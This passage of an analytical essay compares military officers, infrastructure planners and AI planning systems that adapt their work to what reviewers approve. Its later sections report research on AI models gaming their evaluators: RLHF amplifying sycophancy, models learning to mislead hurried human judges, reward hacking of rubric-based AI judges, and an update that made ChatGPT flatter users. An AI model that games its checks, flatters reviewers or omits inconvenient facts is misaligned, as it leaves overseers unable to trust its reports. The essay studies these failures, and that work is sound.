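The two sides also disagreed about why violence in Iraq had fallen after the United States sent more troops there in 2007. Supporters of McChrystal's request credited the troops and their new tactics, while skeptics gave more credit to the Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda. Both explanations fit the fall in violence, but the first was a much stronger argument for sending 40,000 more troops to Afghanistan.

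The officers had good answers to the charge that they had rigged the choice. In March, Obama had announced a strategy that they read as a call for a full counterinsurgency campaign, and they estimated what such a campaign would need. If they believed 20,000 troops would fail, presenting that number as a serious choice would have been misleading. Civilians were still debating whether to defeat the Taliban or only weaken them, and the number of troops needed depended on that aim. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, denied in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that the generals had conspired to force the president's hand.

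Persistent questioning changed the plan despite the framing, and Obama eventually sent 30,000 troops and said that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. The options favored one answer without containing a false statement, but the officers may not have intended this. Officers who sincerely favored 40,000 might have offered the same three.

### Requirements that officers could not meet

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) provides more direct evidence that officers tell their superiors what the system requires. Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers about how they coped with the Army's requirements. The officers included captains at two bases, majors at a third, Pentagon staff officers, and former battalion and brigade commanders at the Army War College, where both men taught. An earlier War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training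 into 256 available days. Commanders could seldom report that they hadn't completed it all.

Officers usually began by denying that they had ever submitted a false report. About twenty minutes into a discussion, the admissions started:

- Some squads had their smartest soldier take an online course nine times, so that every member had a certificate.
- One captain's unit reported for months that 90 percent of its vehicles were ready, though he expected them all to break down if they had to move.
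- Commanders overseas rated partner forces as unready when their own unit arrived and as much improved when it was about to leave.

The people who received the reports often knew they were inaccurate. A Pentagon staff officer said nobody believed the data, and another admitted to having submitted inaccurate figures in an earlier assignment. Wong and Gerras attribute the officers' ease with false reporting to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. Officers who sign hundreds of forms come to treat a signature as a way to get through the bureaucracy.

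Wong and Gerras didn't draw a random sample or report what share of officers admitted to each practice, so their study can't show how common any of this was or establish their claim that most officers routinely lie. The reports were also mainly about training and equipment. The ratings of partner forces come closest to war planning, because a plan might well depend on those forces fighting.

Some of the examples even count against the idea that officers put appearances first. One captain, who had to prepare a slide describing every contact with the enemy, began copying old slides because he had four hours between missions and thought planning the next one mattered more. A contingency plan is different because the document is the main product, and the staff don't have a mission to prepare for the next morning.

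### Projects that look best on paper

Large construction projects offer better numbers. Like military planners, their promoters need approval long before anyone can see the result, but governments usually build what they approve, so researchers can compare forecasts with outcomes. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, reports on 258 transport projects in 20 countries:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun, after inflation |
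|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% |
| Roads | 20.4% |

Nine out of ten projects cost more than forecast, and the estimates did not improve over the 70 years covered. In a related sample of 208 projects, rail lines carried on average 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5 percent more traffic. *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes a later data set of 2,062 projects in 104 countries that Flyvbjerg compiled with Dirk Bester.

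Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical mistakes would fall about equally on both sides of the true figure and would shrink as methods improved. Only the road traffic forecasts fit that pattern. He also doubts that a whole profession could stay innocently optimistic for 70 years. He and a consulting firm interviewed planners in Britain, who said they often knew a budget was too low but found it hard to say so, because high costs hurt the chance of national funding. One described getting a project approved as "passing the test". Flyvbjerg concludes that the projects that look best on paper tend to have the largest hidden costs, so the worst projects are more likely to be approved.

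Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject both his methods and his claim that delusion and deception cause overruns. They would measure overruns from the budget in the construction contract, which is set later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Critics also point out that changes of scope can raise costs without anyone having lied, as when a city adds two stations to a rail line after approving it. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, add that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to plan as if everything will go well, comes from flawed methods.

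In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply that overruns should be measured from the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people making that decision had accurate information. This is right for plan review too, because a Secretary relies on the estimate available at approval. They concede that the 258 projects are not a representative sample, but think the sample understates overruns because managers of bad projects are less likely to release their figures. They now name "behavioral bias" as the root cause, which can include honest optimism as well as deceit.

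The size of the overruns is therefore better established than the motive, especially since the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described can occur without dishonesty. The interviews are stronger evidence that some planners deliberately skewed their figures, though they can't show how many did.

Military planners most resemble construction planners in their incentives when a plan is up for approval. Both know more than the reviewer, and both may have left the job before the result is known. Construction forecasters' record didn't improve even though they see how their projects turn out, which is discouraging for officers, who rarely see a plan carried out. But a rail promoter gains when construction starts, whereas few officers gain from starting a war. An overly optimistic war plan could also put an officer's friends in danger, a risk the promoter doesn't face with a low cost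 estimate.

### The case that probing improves plans

The historian Eliot Cohen gives the strongest historical defense of civilian review in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studies Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals relentlessly about military details. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak bluntly and repeatedly, but the civilian has the final word.

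Churchill questioned a 1941 exercise that assumed Germany had landed five divisions on the Norfolk coast and had them all fighting within 48 hours. He asked how many ships had carried them and what had protected the ships. He also suggested that the same staff officers work out how Britain could land an equal force in France. General Alan Brooke, who commanded the home forces, answered, and Churchill questioned his answers. The staff may have made the enemy too strong, which mattered because troops kept at home to stop an invasion couldn't fight in the Middle East.

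Presentation alone is rarely enough to prepare for questions like these, because each answer leads to another question and a staff that hasn't done the calculation soon runs out of things to say. In the ten-hour example, Churchill was raising the reward for substance. Planners who expect such a reviewer will do the work beforehand, so adapting to the reviewer makes their plans better.

However, Cohen's four leaders all won their wars, and he chose them because they were great. Hitler also questioned his generals about details and overruled them, with terrible results. Cohen could fairly answer that Hitler punished blunt replies, so there was no real dialogue. Still, we can't tell from four successes how often ordinary politicians help by probing.

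Officers also have reasons unrelated to review for writing good plans. *Principled Agents* (2017) amends Feaver's theory to include the culture of the military services, which shapes how officers behave even when nobody is watching. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people do some work willingly without a reward. Wong and Gerras cite a survey of more than 20,000 members of the Army in which 93 percent said that the Army's values, including honor and integrity, matched their own.

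The strongest reason is that people the planners know may have to carry out the plan. In the ten-hour example, moving an hour from presentation to substance loses only half a point. Officers who care even slightly more about their comrades than about that half point will choose substance, whatever the reviewer asks.

### When the planners have moved on

This motive is weaker, though not absent, because officers rotate and most plans are never used. Suppose the officers think there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will use the plan while their friends are still in the units it would send. An hour spent on substance then has to be worth ten points to them if war comes, because 5 percent of ten points is half a point. Most officers would surely value a friend's life at more than ten points in a review. But they would also have to believe that this particular hour might save someone, and that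 is hard to believe when it is the ninth hour spent on a second harbor, for a war that will probably never happen.

Wong and Gerras found that dishonesty comes more easily when its consequences are distant or unknown, and the consequences of an unused plan are very distant. Officers can also tell themselves that approval comes first, since a plan the Secretary rejects won't protect anybody. So they might spend their time on presentation even though they care deeply about the troops.

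Both effects are probably real, and a single review could produce both. Some comparisons would help show which is larger:

| What to compare | If planners mostly learn to pass | If planners mostly learn to plan |
|---|---|---|
| The same plan before and after review, played against an enemy team that doesn't know which version it has | The enemy team wins about as often | The enemy team wins less often |
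| Faults that reviewers usually ask about and faults they never ask about | Only the first kind becomes rarer | Both kinds become rarer |
| Risk ratings over several years | They change around reviews and changes of command | They change when the enemy or the forces change |
| Plans by officers who would take part and plans by officers about to leave | Similar scores, but the second group's plans are weaker | Similar scores and similar plans |

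None of these comparisons is perfect. Fixing only the faults that reviewers ask about is an improvement if those faults are the important ones, and officers about to leave may simply have less time. The first comparison is the most direct, especially if the department chose at random which plans got a demanding review. The department could do this with existing plans, without waiting for a war, but outsiders would probably never see the results.

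## Why AI planners trained on approval adapt to the reviewer

Officers who work on the island plan may know people who would sail under it, which gives them a personal reason to want it to work. An AI planner has no such ties. What it drafts depends largely on what its developers rewarded in training, and they often reward whatever judges rate highly. If judges rate reassurance highly, the planner may write a more reassuring paragraph about the first harbor instead of adding a second harbor to the plan.

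### Rating, scoring and adjusting

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Its developers then train it to give better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. The model first learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings depend partly on whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

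People can't rate every response in a long training run, so software does most of the scoring. Developers can show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Or they can write a rubric, a fixed list of requirements, and have an AI judge check each response against it. If either scorer keeps making the same mistake, training reinforces the responses that score well because of it.

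An AI planner can adapt to its reviewers without intending to deceive them, just as officers can when they copy the last approved plan. If briefs that leave out harbor mines happen to score slightly better, training makes such briefs more common.

### How a slight preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how much a small bias in people's ratings can grow under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version of this training that learns from human preferences. In their model, training multiplies the chance of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward responses, then rescales the chances so they add up to 1.

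Suppose the Secretary has said that he expects the ally to open its port at once. An AI system accepts this in 40 percent of its briefs and questions it in the other 60 percent. Raters who compare one brief of each kind prefer the accepting one 60 percent of the time. The standard formula for turning such comparisons into rewards gives the accepting briefs an advantage of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, so training multiplies their odds by 1.5^β:

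| Strength of training (β) | Odds multiplied by | Briefs that accept the Secretary's view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 84% |
| 10 | 58 | 97% |

The raters preferred the questioning brief in four comparisons out of ten, but strong training almost eliminates it. Generating several drafts and submitting the one with the highest reward has much the same effect without any further training. If each draft has a 40 percent chance of being an accepting brief, and accepting briefs always get higher rewards than questioning ones, a system that writes five drafts will submit an accepting brief 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6^5).

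Real briefs also differ in quality, so the effect would be less regular. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement with false beliefs grows only if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-rated ones. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough, even when such answers score worse on average. The effect nearly vanishes if the model already gives the correct answer so reliably that it hardly ever writes the agreeing one. In their computer experiments, rewards that favored agreement were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup tested.

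The bias seems to start with the raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and that people in existing preference data were more likely to choose responses that matched a user's views. Developers often check whether raters agree, but raters who share working conditions may share a bias. If they are all in a hurry, for example, they may all miss the same fault.

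### Where a planning system could meet this pressure

| Where the pressure comes in | On the island plan | Evidence from military systems |
|---|---|---|
| General training, before the military buys the model | Ordinary users' ratings have made the model too agreeable | Military planners use commercial models |
| Tuning on verdicts about plans | Developers train the model on which plans officers or reviewers approved | Conjecture |
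| Many drafts | Software writes 500 versions and submits the one with the highest score | Conjecture, for plans that go to the Secretary |
| Revision within one conversation | An officer keeps asking for changes until the draft looks easy to approve | Probable, since planners have these tools |

Defense One (2026) reported in March that American military planners, including some in the Middle East, were still using Anthropic's AI products while the Pentagon worked to replace them. Anthropic officials learned only after the 3 January raid into Venezuela that planners had used the company's tools for it. One official worried most that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Google's Gemini is part of the Defense Department's GenAI.mil suite, according to Small Wars Journal. These reports show that planners use models with general commercial training, but not that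 the training made any plan worse.

Training a planner on reviewers' verdicts would directly reward it for producing plans they approve. A Secretary probably approves too few plans to train a model on, so developers would more likely collect ratings from staff officers or turn the Joint Chiefs' five tests into a rubric. A later section covers keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training.

A model can adapt a plan to its reviewer within a conversation, without retraining. If an officer tells a chatbot that the Secretary will balk at the number of ships, it can return a plan with fewer. The pressure comes from the officer in this case, but a model that objects is more useful than one that simply cuts the ships.

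### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, which they could check by writing and running tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

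Wen and colleagues designed the scorer for the programming task to imitate hurried judges. Judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the scorer rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. A Secretary who asks the same two questions about every plan gives planners a similar target.

| Task and scorer used in training | Change in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
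|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points on the first reading experiment and 18.3 points on programming. The models barely improved at the tasks. On programming, the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a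 model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

Much of this may be due to faults in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the experiment's code. On the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it had no way to reward the right answer. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to answer the question in more than 85 percent of cases, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

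Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the one with the general chat scorer. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. Training then raised the share of correct answers from about half to about 70 percent, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting its scorer. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original effect didn't return, so that effect seems fragile. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or correct the programming task, where training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

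Wen and colleagues replied that hiding the passage was realistic, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. The critique still badly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. But the faulty setup resembles part of plan review, because neither the planner nor the Secretary can look up whether the enemy will mine the harbor. They can look up how fast the port unloads ships, and the corrected experiment suggests that training would make the planner more accurate on such questions. Approval-based training may therefore be most dangerous on questions about the enemy that nobody can check in peacetime.

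### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, probably combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so this is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment. But it involved a real product and ordinary commercial training, unlike the experiments on small models.

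The update had also passed a review. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The company saw the problem within days because people were using the model, whereas a contingency plan can sit unused for years.

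### Military yes-men

Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examines the possible effects of sycophancy in AI that supports targeting and other military planning. In an example from the Asser Institute's summary of the article (2025), a system tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik expects sycophancy to reinforce officers' existing biases in the short term and to make military organizations trust AI too much in the long term.

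Kwik proposes two main remedies. Developers can train models on examples that challenge mistaken assumptions, and penalize them for agreeing when the user is wrong. Armed forces can teach officers to avoid language that invites agreement. For the island plan, an officer would ask the system how many soldiers the port can unload in a day, instead of asking it to confirm that the port can unload 800. Kwik considers the second remedy necessary because developers can never remove sycophancy entirely. He also suggests procedures to limit the damage when it occurs.

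His article is theoretical and doesn't measure sycophancy in any military system. The danger he describes would also often arise before review, because the system agrees with whoever is using it. If the staff already believes the harbor is safe, a sycophantic assistant makes that belief harder to change, and the Secretary then receives a plan that both the officers and the software's output seem to support.

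### Agreeing with a reviewer and satisfying a check

An AI planner could adapt to a Secretary's opinions or to the checks he applies. If a Secretary says that the ally will surely open its port, a sycophantic system writes that he is right. If another Secretary gives no opinion but insists on a sensitivity test for late permission, a system that has learned to satisfy this check tests a delay of only one day. A Secretary could expose the sycophantic system by hiding his views, but this would not expose the other system, because the check is the same whatever he believes.

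Evidence that AI systems agree with people's opinions only partly supports the claim that they learn to satisfy checks. The formulas of Shapira and colleagues apply to any feature that high-scoring answers have too often, which could include a reassuring sensitivity test. The ChatGPT update also suggests that flawed ratings can affect a finished product. But agreeing is easy, and some checks are hard to satisfy without doing the work. For example, a plan might have to show the landing date for every combination of late permission and slow unloading. Researchers have also mostly measured open agreement with users' claims, and have paid less attention to framing and omission, which are how a weak plan would get past a check.

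### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Experiments with rubrics test the second kind of adaptation more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric for that question, and three stronger AI judges later scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

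With a weak judge in training, the model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the requirements that the training judge had begun to mark as met. The share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a better training judge, the share ranged from 15 to 28 percent and didn't rise. The weak judge might mark a two-part requirement as met when the answer satisfied only one part, or credit the answer with something it hadn't stated. On the island plan, such a judge would mark "names a second port and shows that it can unload the force" as met when the plan only names the port.

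The better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In medicine, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without one. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics' design, which put 90.2 percent of the weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6 percent on being correct or avoiding undesirable content. Listing every way a plan could be wrong is much harder than listing what a good plan includes.

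Scoring answers by adding up points can also reward worse answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical questions raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The reason was visible in the rubric before training began, since naming one more item in an answer raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A revised rubric gave points for a group of requirements only if the answer met all of them and avoided a specified failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

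Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report a similar pattern in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, where some aspects of quality systematically decline as the total score rises. This doesn't happen in every field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's creative and professional writing almost every time and its dialogue more often than not, but they disagreed sharply with each other about science.

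These results concern medicine far more than planning, and AI systems did nearly all the judging. The models were also much smaller than the ones planners can buy, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation of the weak judge grew about as much in a model more than four times the size. In planning, the likely counterpart is a system that adds annexes on weather, fuel and medical evacuation and loses almost no points for ignoring mines. A human Secretary can send a plan back for one fatal gap instead of adding up points, and the old rules on "execution-critical" comments also singled out such gaps. The risk is greater if an AI judge scores the drafts and the staff sends him only the highest-scoring one.

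### Pleasing a different reviewer

The judge used to train an AI planner will rarely be the Secretary. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, much of the model's improvement under a weak judge did not show up in stronger judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by how much higher the training judge scores a model's answers than a stronger judge from another company's model family does. A Secretary who looks for different things should therefore catch some of the faults that the training judge missed.

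Persuasive skill may carry over better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model to change another AI model's opinion on debate topics, rewarding it only for how far the opinion moved on a seven-point scale. Training raised the average shift over three rounds of messages from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a model from another company that was not used in training, the average shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points.

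This training deliberately rewarded persuasion, so it doesn't show what a model learns from ordinary ratings. The listeners were also AI models. People checked that one of them changed its opinions reasonably, but nobody measured whether the messages persuaded people. Even after training, a single message had almost no effect on the listener used in training, and nearly all the effect came over several rounds. A plan also goes through several rounds before the Secretary signs it, but his staff can check the planner's claims between meetings, while the AI listeners had only the messages.

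## What tests of AI-written plans have measured

The experiments on training mostly used medical questions, short programs and debates. Fewer tests have tried AI on military planning. The US Air Force has compared planning software with human operators, researchers have graded briefs written by AI systems, and two military colleges have tried such tools in exercises. None of these tests was a civilian review, and none shows a planner gaming a reviewer. A Secretary may still hear their results when a staff proposes to plan with AI. The Secretary would then need to know whether a figure measures how acceptable the plans looked to a judge or how often they would succeed against an enemy.

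### Six thousand answers in an hour

In 2025 the Air Force ran three short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Six companies and an in-house team built planning software for each of the last two. The task in DASH-2, held that summer, was to choose the best available weapon for a given target, a far smaller problem than writing a contingency plan.

The Air Force's official account, Deb Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, was more cautious. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software took about eight seconds to offer ten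 courses of action, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to offer three, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. This was an estimate, not the result of a second test. If it was right, one missing consideration had made at least a fifth of that company's recommendations invalid.

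Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If 70 percent are valid, 90 are not, and an officer who spends one minute on each of the 300 would need five hours to check them all. In practice the officer will look at the top few. Ohlund said the software could rank its options by the commander's intent, but a ranking helps only if it accounts for the fault. If the software doesn't account for cloud when it proposes weapons, it probably won't when it ranks them, so an infrared weapon that is very accurate in clear weather could rank above a less accurate one that works through cloud. This is the selection problem from the example of a hundred plans.

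### 97 percent against 48 percent

In DASH-3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on broader problems. They had to plan an airstrike, find somewhere to land aircraft whose base had been damaged, or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

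Neither Henley nor Ohlund says who judged the options, what rule the judges used, or whether they knew which options came from software. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is close to the Joint Chiefs' test of feasibility. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tested the options against an enemy who reacted, so the 97 percent figure measures how many options a judge would accept rather than how many would succeed.

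The experiment also gave the software several advantages, which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The company behind the best tool had prepared the data in advance. It had put the figures into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material for the software.
- The organizers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
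- Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the people, working under deliberate time pressure, often forgot or misremembered it.

A real staff in a crisis would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, so the last two conditions are not unfair. Prepared data is a more serious difficulty, because in war data arrives late and partly wrong, and the enemy tries to corrupt it.

The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, so part of it is probably luck. If six tools each got 90 percent of their options right in the long run, and each proposed 30, the best of the six would score about 96 percent on average. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score lower next time.

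Weather received little attention. The simulation could not handle it fully, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The fault that General Claude described after DASH-2 therefore had fewer chances to appear.

Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces could execute. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the generated options as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

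The Air Force continued the series in 2026. After an event in the early summer, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous successes. The next event was in July, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In the same article, Henley says that software assessed each trial as it happened and showed the results to the companies' developers. The measures concerned how the process ran, and Henley gives no figures for the quality of the plans. Developers who can see a measure of speed after every trial will probably improve speed first.

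### What twenty models left out

A more detailed test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), had twenty AI models write the brief that a staff produces during mission analysis, the first step of planning. Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, including intelligence reports, orders and legal annexes. Some of the reports were unconfirmed, and some of the figures conflicted.

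The experts also wrote a rubric for each crisis, with 1,257 requirements in all. Of these, 1,100 are points that a sound brief should make, and the other 157 are specific mistakes, such as treating an intelligence assessment of moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. An AI judge, GPT-5.6, marked each requirement as met or not met. It had the right answers but not the documents.

On the main score, a brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each item it covers and loses 9 or 5 for each mistake. For the island plan, a brief might earn 9 points for saying that everything depends on one port, 5 for listing the unloading rate as an assumption and 2 for mentioning the tides, and lose 9 for stating as a fact that the ally will open the port. A brief that covered all three items but made the mistake would score 7 out of 16, or 0.44. A brief that missed the tides but avoided the mistake would score 14 out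 of 16, or 0.88.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the requirements right, and the worst got 38 percent. The models did better when they could find the answer in the documents than when they had to work it out. Across the sixteen main models, briefs included 58 percent of the points that a single document stated, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that the writer had to infer. Results also varied by the part of the brief:

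| Part of the brief | Expected points that the briefs included |
|---|---|
| What the force must do and must not do | 72% |
| The mission and purpose of the higher headquarters | 66% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| What the commander needs to know before deciding | 31% |

A civilian reviewer such as the Secretary depends heavily on the list of assumptions and the discussion of risk (the middle of this table) to find a plan's weaknesses. The briefs left out or mishandled more than half of what the experts expected in those parts.

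### Failures with no wrong sentence

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the missed points by searching the judge's explanations for keywords. About 60 percent were omitted entirely, 8 percent were incomplete, and fewer than 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content.

That last figure makes the briefs sound more accurate than they were. The keyword search couldn't classify 28 percent of the failures. The count also covers only points that should have been in the brief, and those usually fail because they are missing. The rubric records mistakes separately, and every model averaged three to five per brief, about two of them critical. Mistakes were most common in the section on known facts, where the models made 44 percent of the mistakes the rubric listed.

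Omissions, however, are harder for a reviewer to detect. In one crisis, set around Cuba, a document names seven governments that had offered patrols or agreed to take in refugees. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that cites the relevant paragraph three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". A reader who checked the citations would find them genuine, and the missing names would go unnoticed until a staff officer had to call the embassies.

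The same brief lists the Cuban government's weaknesses and, in another section, calls for releasing evidence of killings. It never explains how protecting civilians would weaken the government, which was the operation's central idea. Because all the facts are present, a hurried reader could easily supply the argument without noticing that the brief doesn't make it.

These omissions aren't evidence that the models were trying to win a reviewer's approval, because a model that fails to draw an inference can produce the same incomplete brief. The results also don't show whether training on approval made the omissions more common, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training.

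### Scores and length

Each brief could have up to 3,000 words, and the researchers cut anything beyond that before grading, so the cuts may explain part of what was missing. But the models were just as weak on decision points and information needs in the 285 briefs that stayed under the limit.

Under the limit, models that wrote longer briefs tended to score only slightly better. The rank correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.26, where 1 would mean that length and score ranked the models in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Without the limit, the correlation rose to 0.70 and eighteen of the twenty models scored higher. Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words instead of 2,300, and its score rose from 0.49 to 0.56.

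Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the models can provide more relevant information than fits in a brief of normal length, so the limit also tests whether they can choose what matters. That is plausible, since a longer brief can contain more of what a staff needs. But adding text also carries little risk of losing points, because only about 13 percent of the rubric's total weight penalizes mistakes. That share is not much higher than in the medical rubrics that led models to write longer and less accurate answers. A developer who trained a planner on this rubric without a word limit would probably get very long briefs, and a Secretary could miss the harbor mines even though the brief mentioned them.

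### How much the scores can tell a reviewer

Four military planners graded a sample of 190 judgments for comparison with the AI judge. Agreement among the planners was modest, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they split two against two on 26 of the judgments. The AI judge agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the other 164, so it agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was weakest on the listed mistakes, partly because the wording of those items confused the graders, so the counts of mistakes are less reliable than the counts of omissions.

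Two AI judges from other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one grader, but it doesn't show that a brief with a higher score is a better mission analysis. To show that, experts would have to read whole briefs alongside the documents and rate them, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge they have not done.

The researchers also had no human-written briefs to compare with the models' briefs. A human team needs a week or more to write one, and the researchers used the experts' time for the rubrics instead. A good staff might meet 90 percent of the requirements or 55 percent, so the best model's score of 62 percent doesn't show whether it is worse than the officers it would assist.

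Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which makes a military planning system called Donovan. A finding that models on their own miss a great deal could help a company that sells systems built around models. The authors have published all the documents, rubrics, briefs and verdicts, so others can check the results more easily. But developers can also train on the rubrics, and a high score would then mean less.

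MA-Bench comes closer to measuring acceptability than success. It tests whether a brief contains what experts think it should, at a stage when there is not yet a course of action that an enemy could defeat. But its rubrics are much more demanding than a reader's general impression, and they give no credit for fluent writing.

### Officers using the tools

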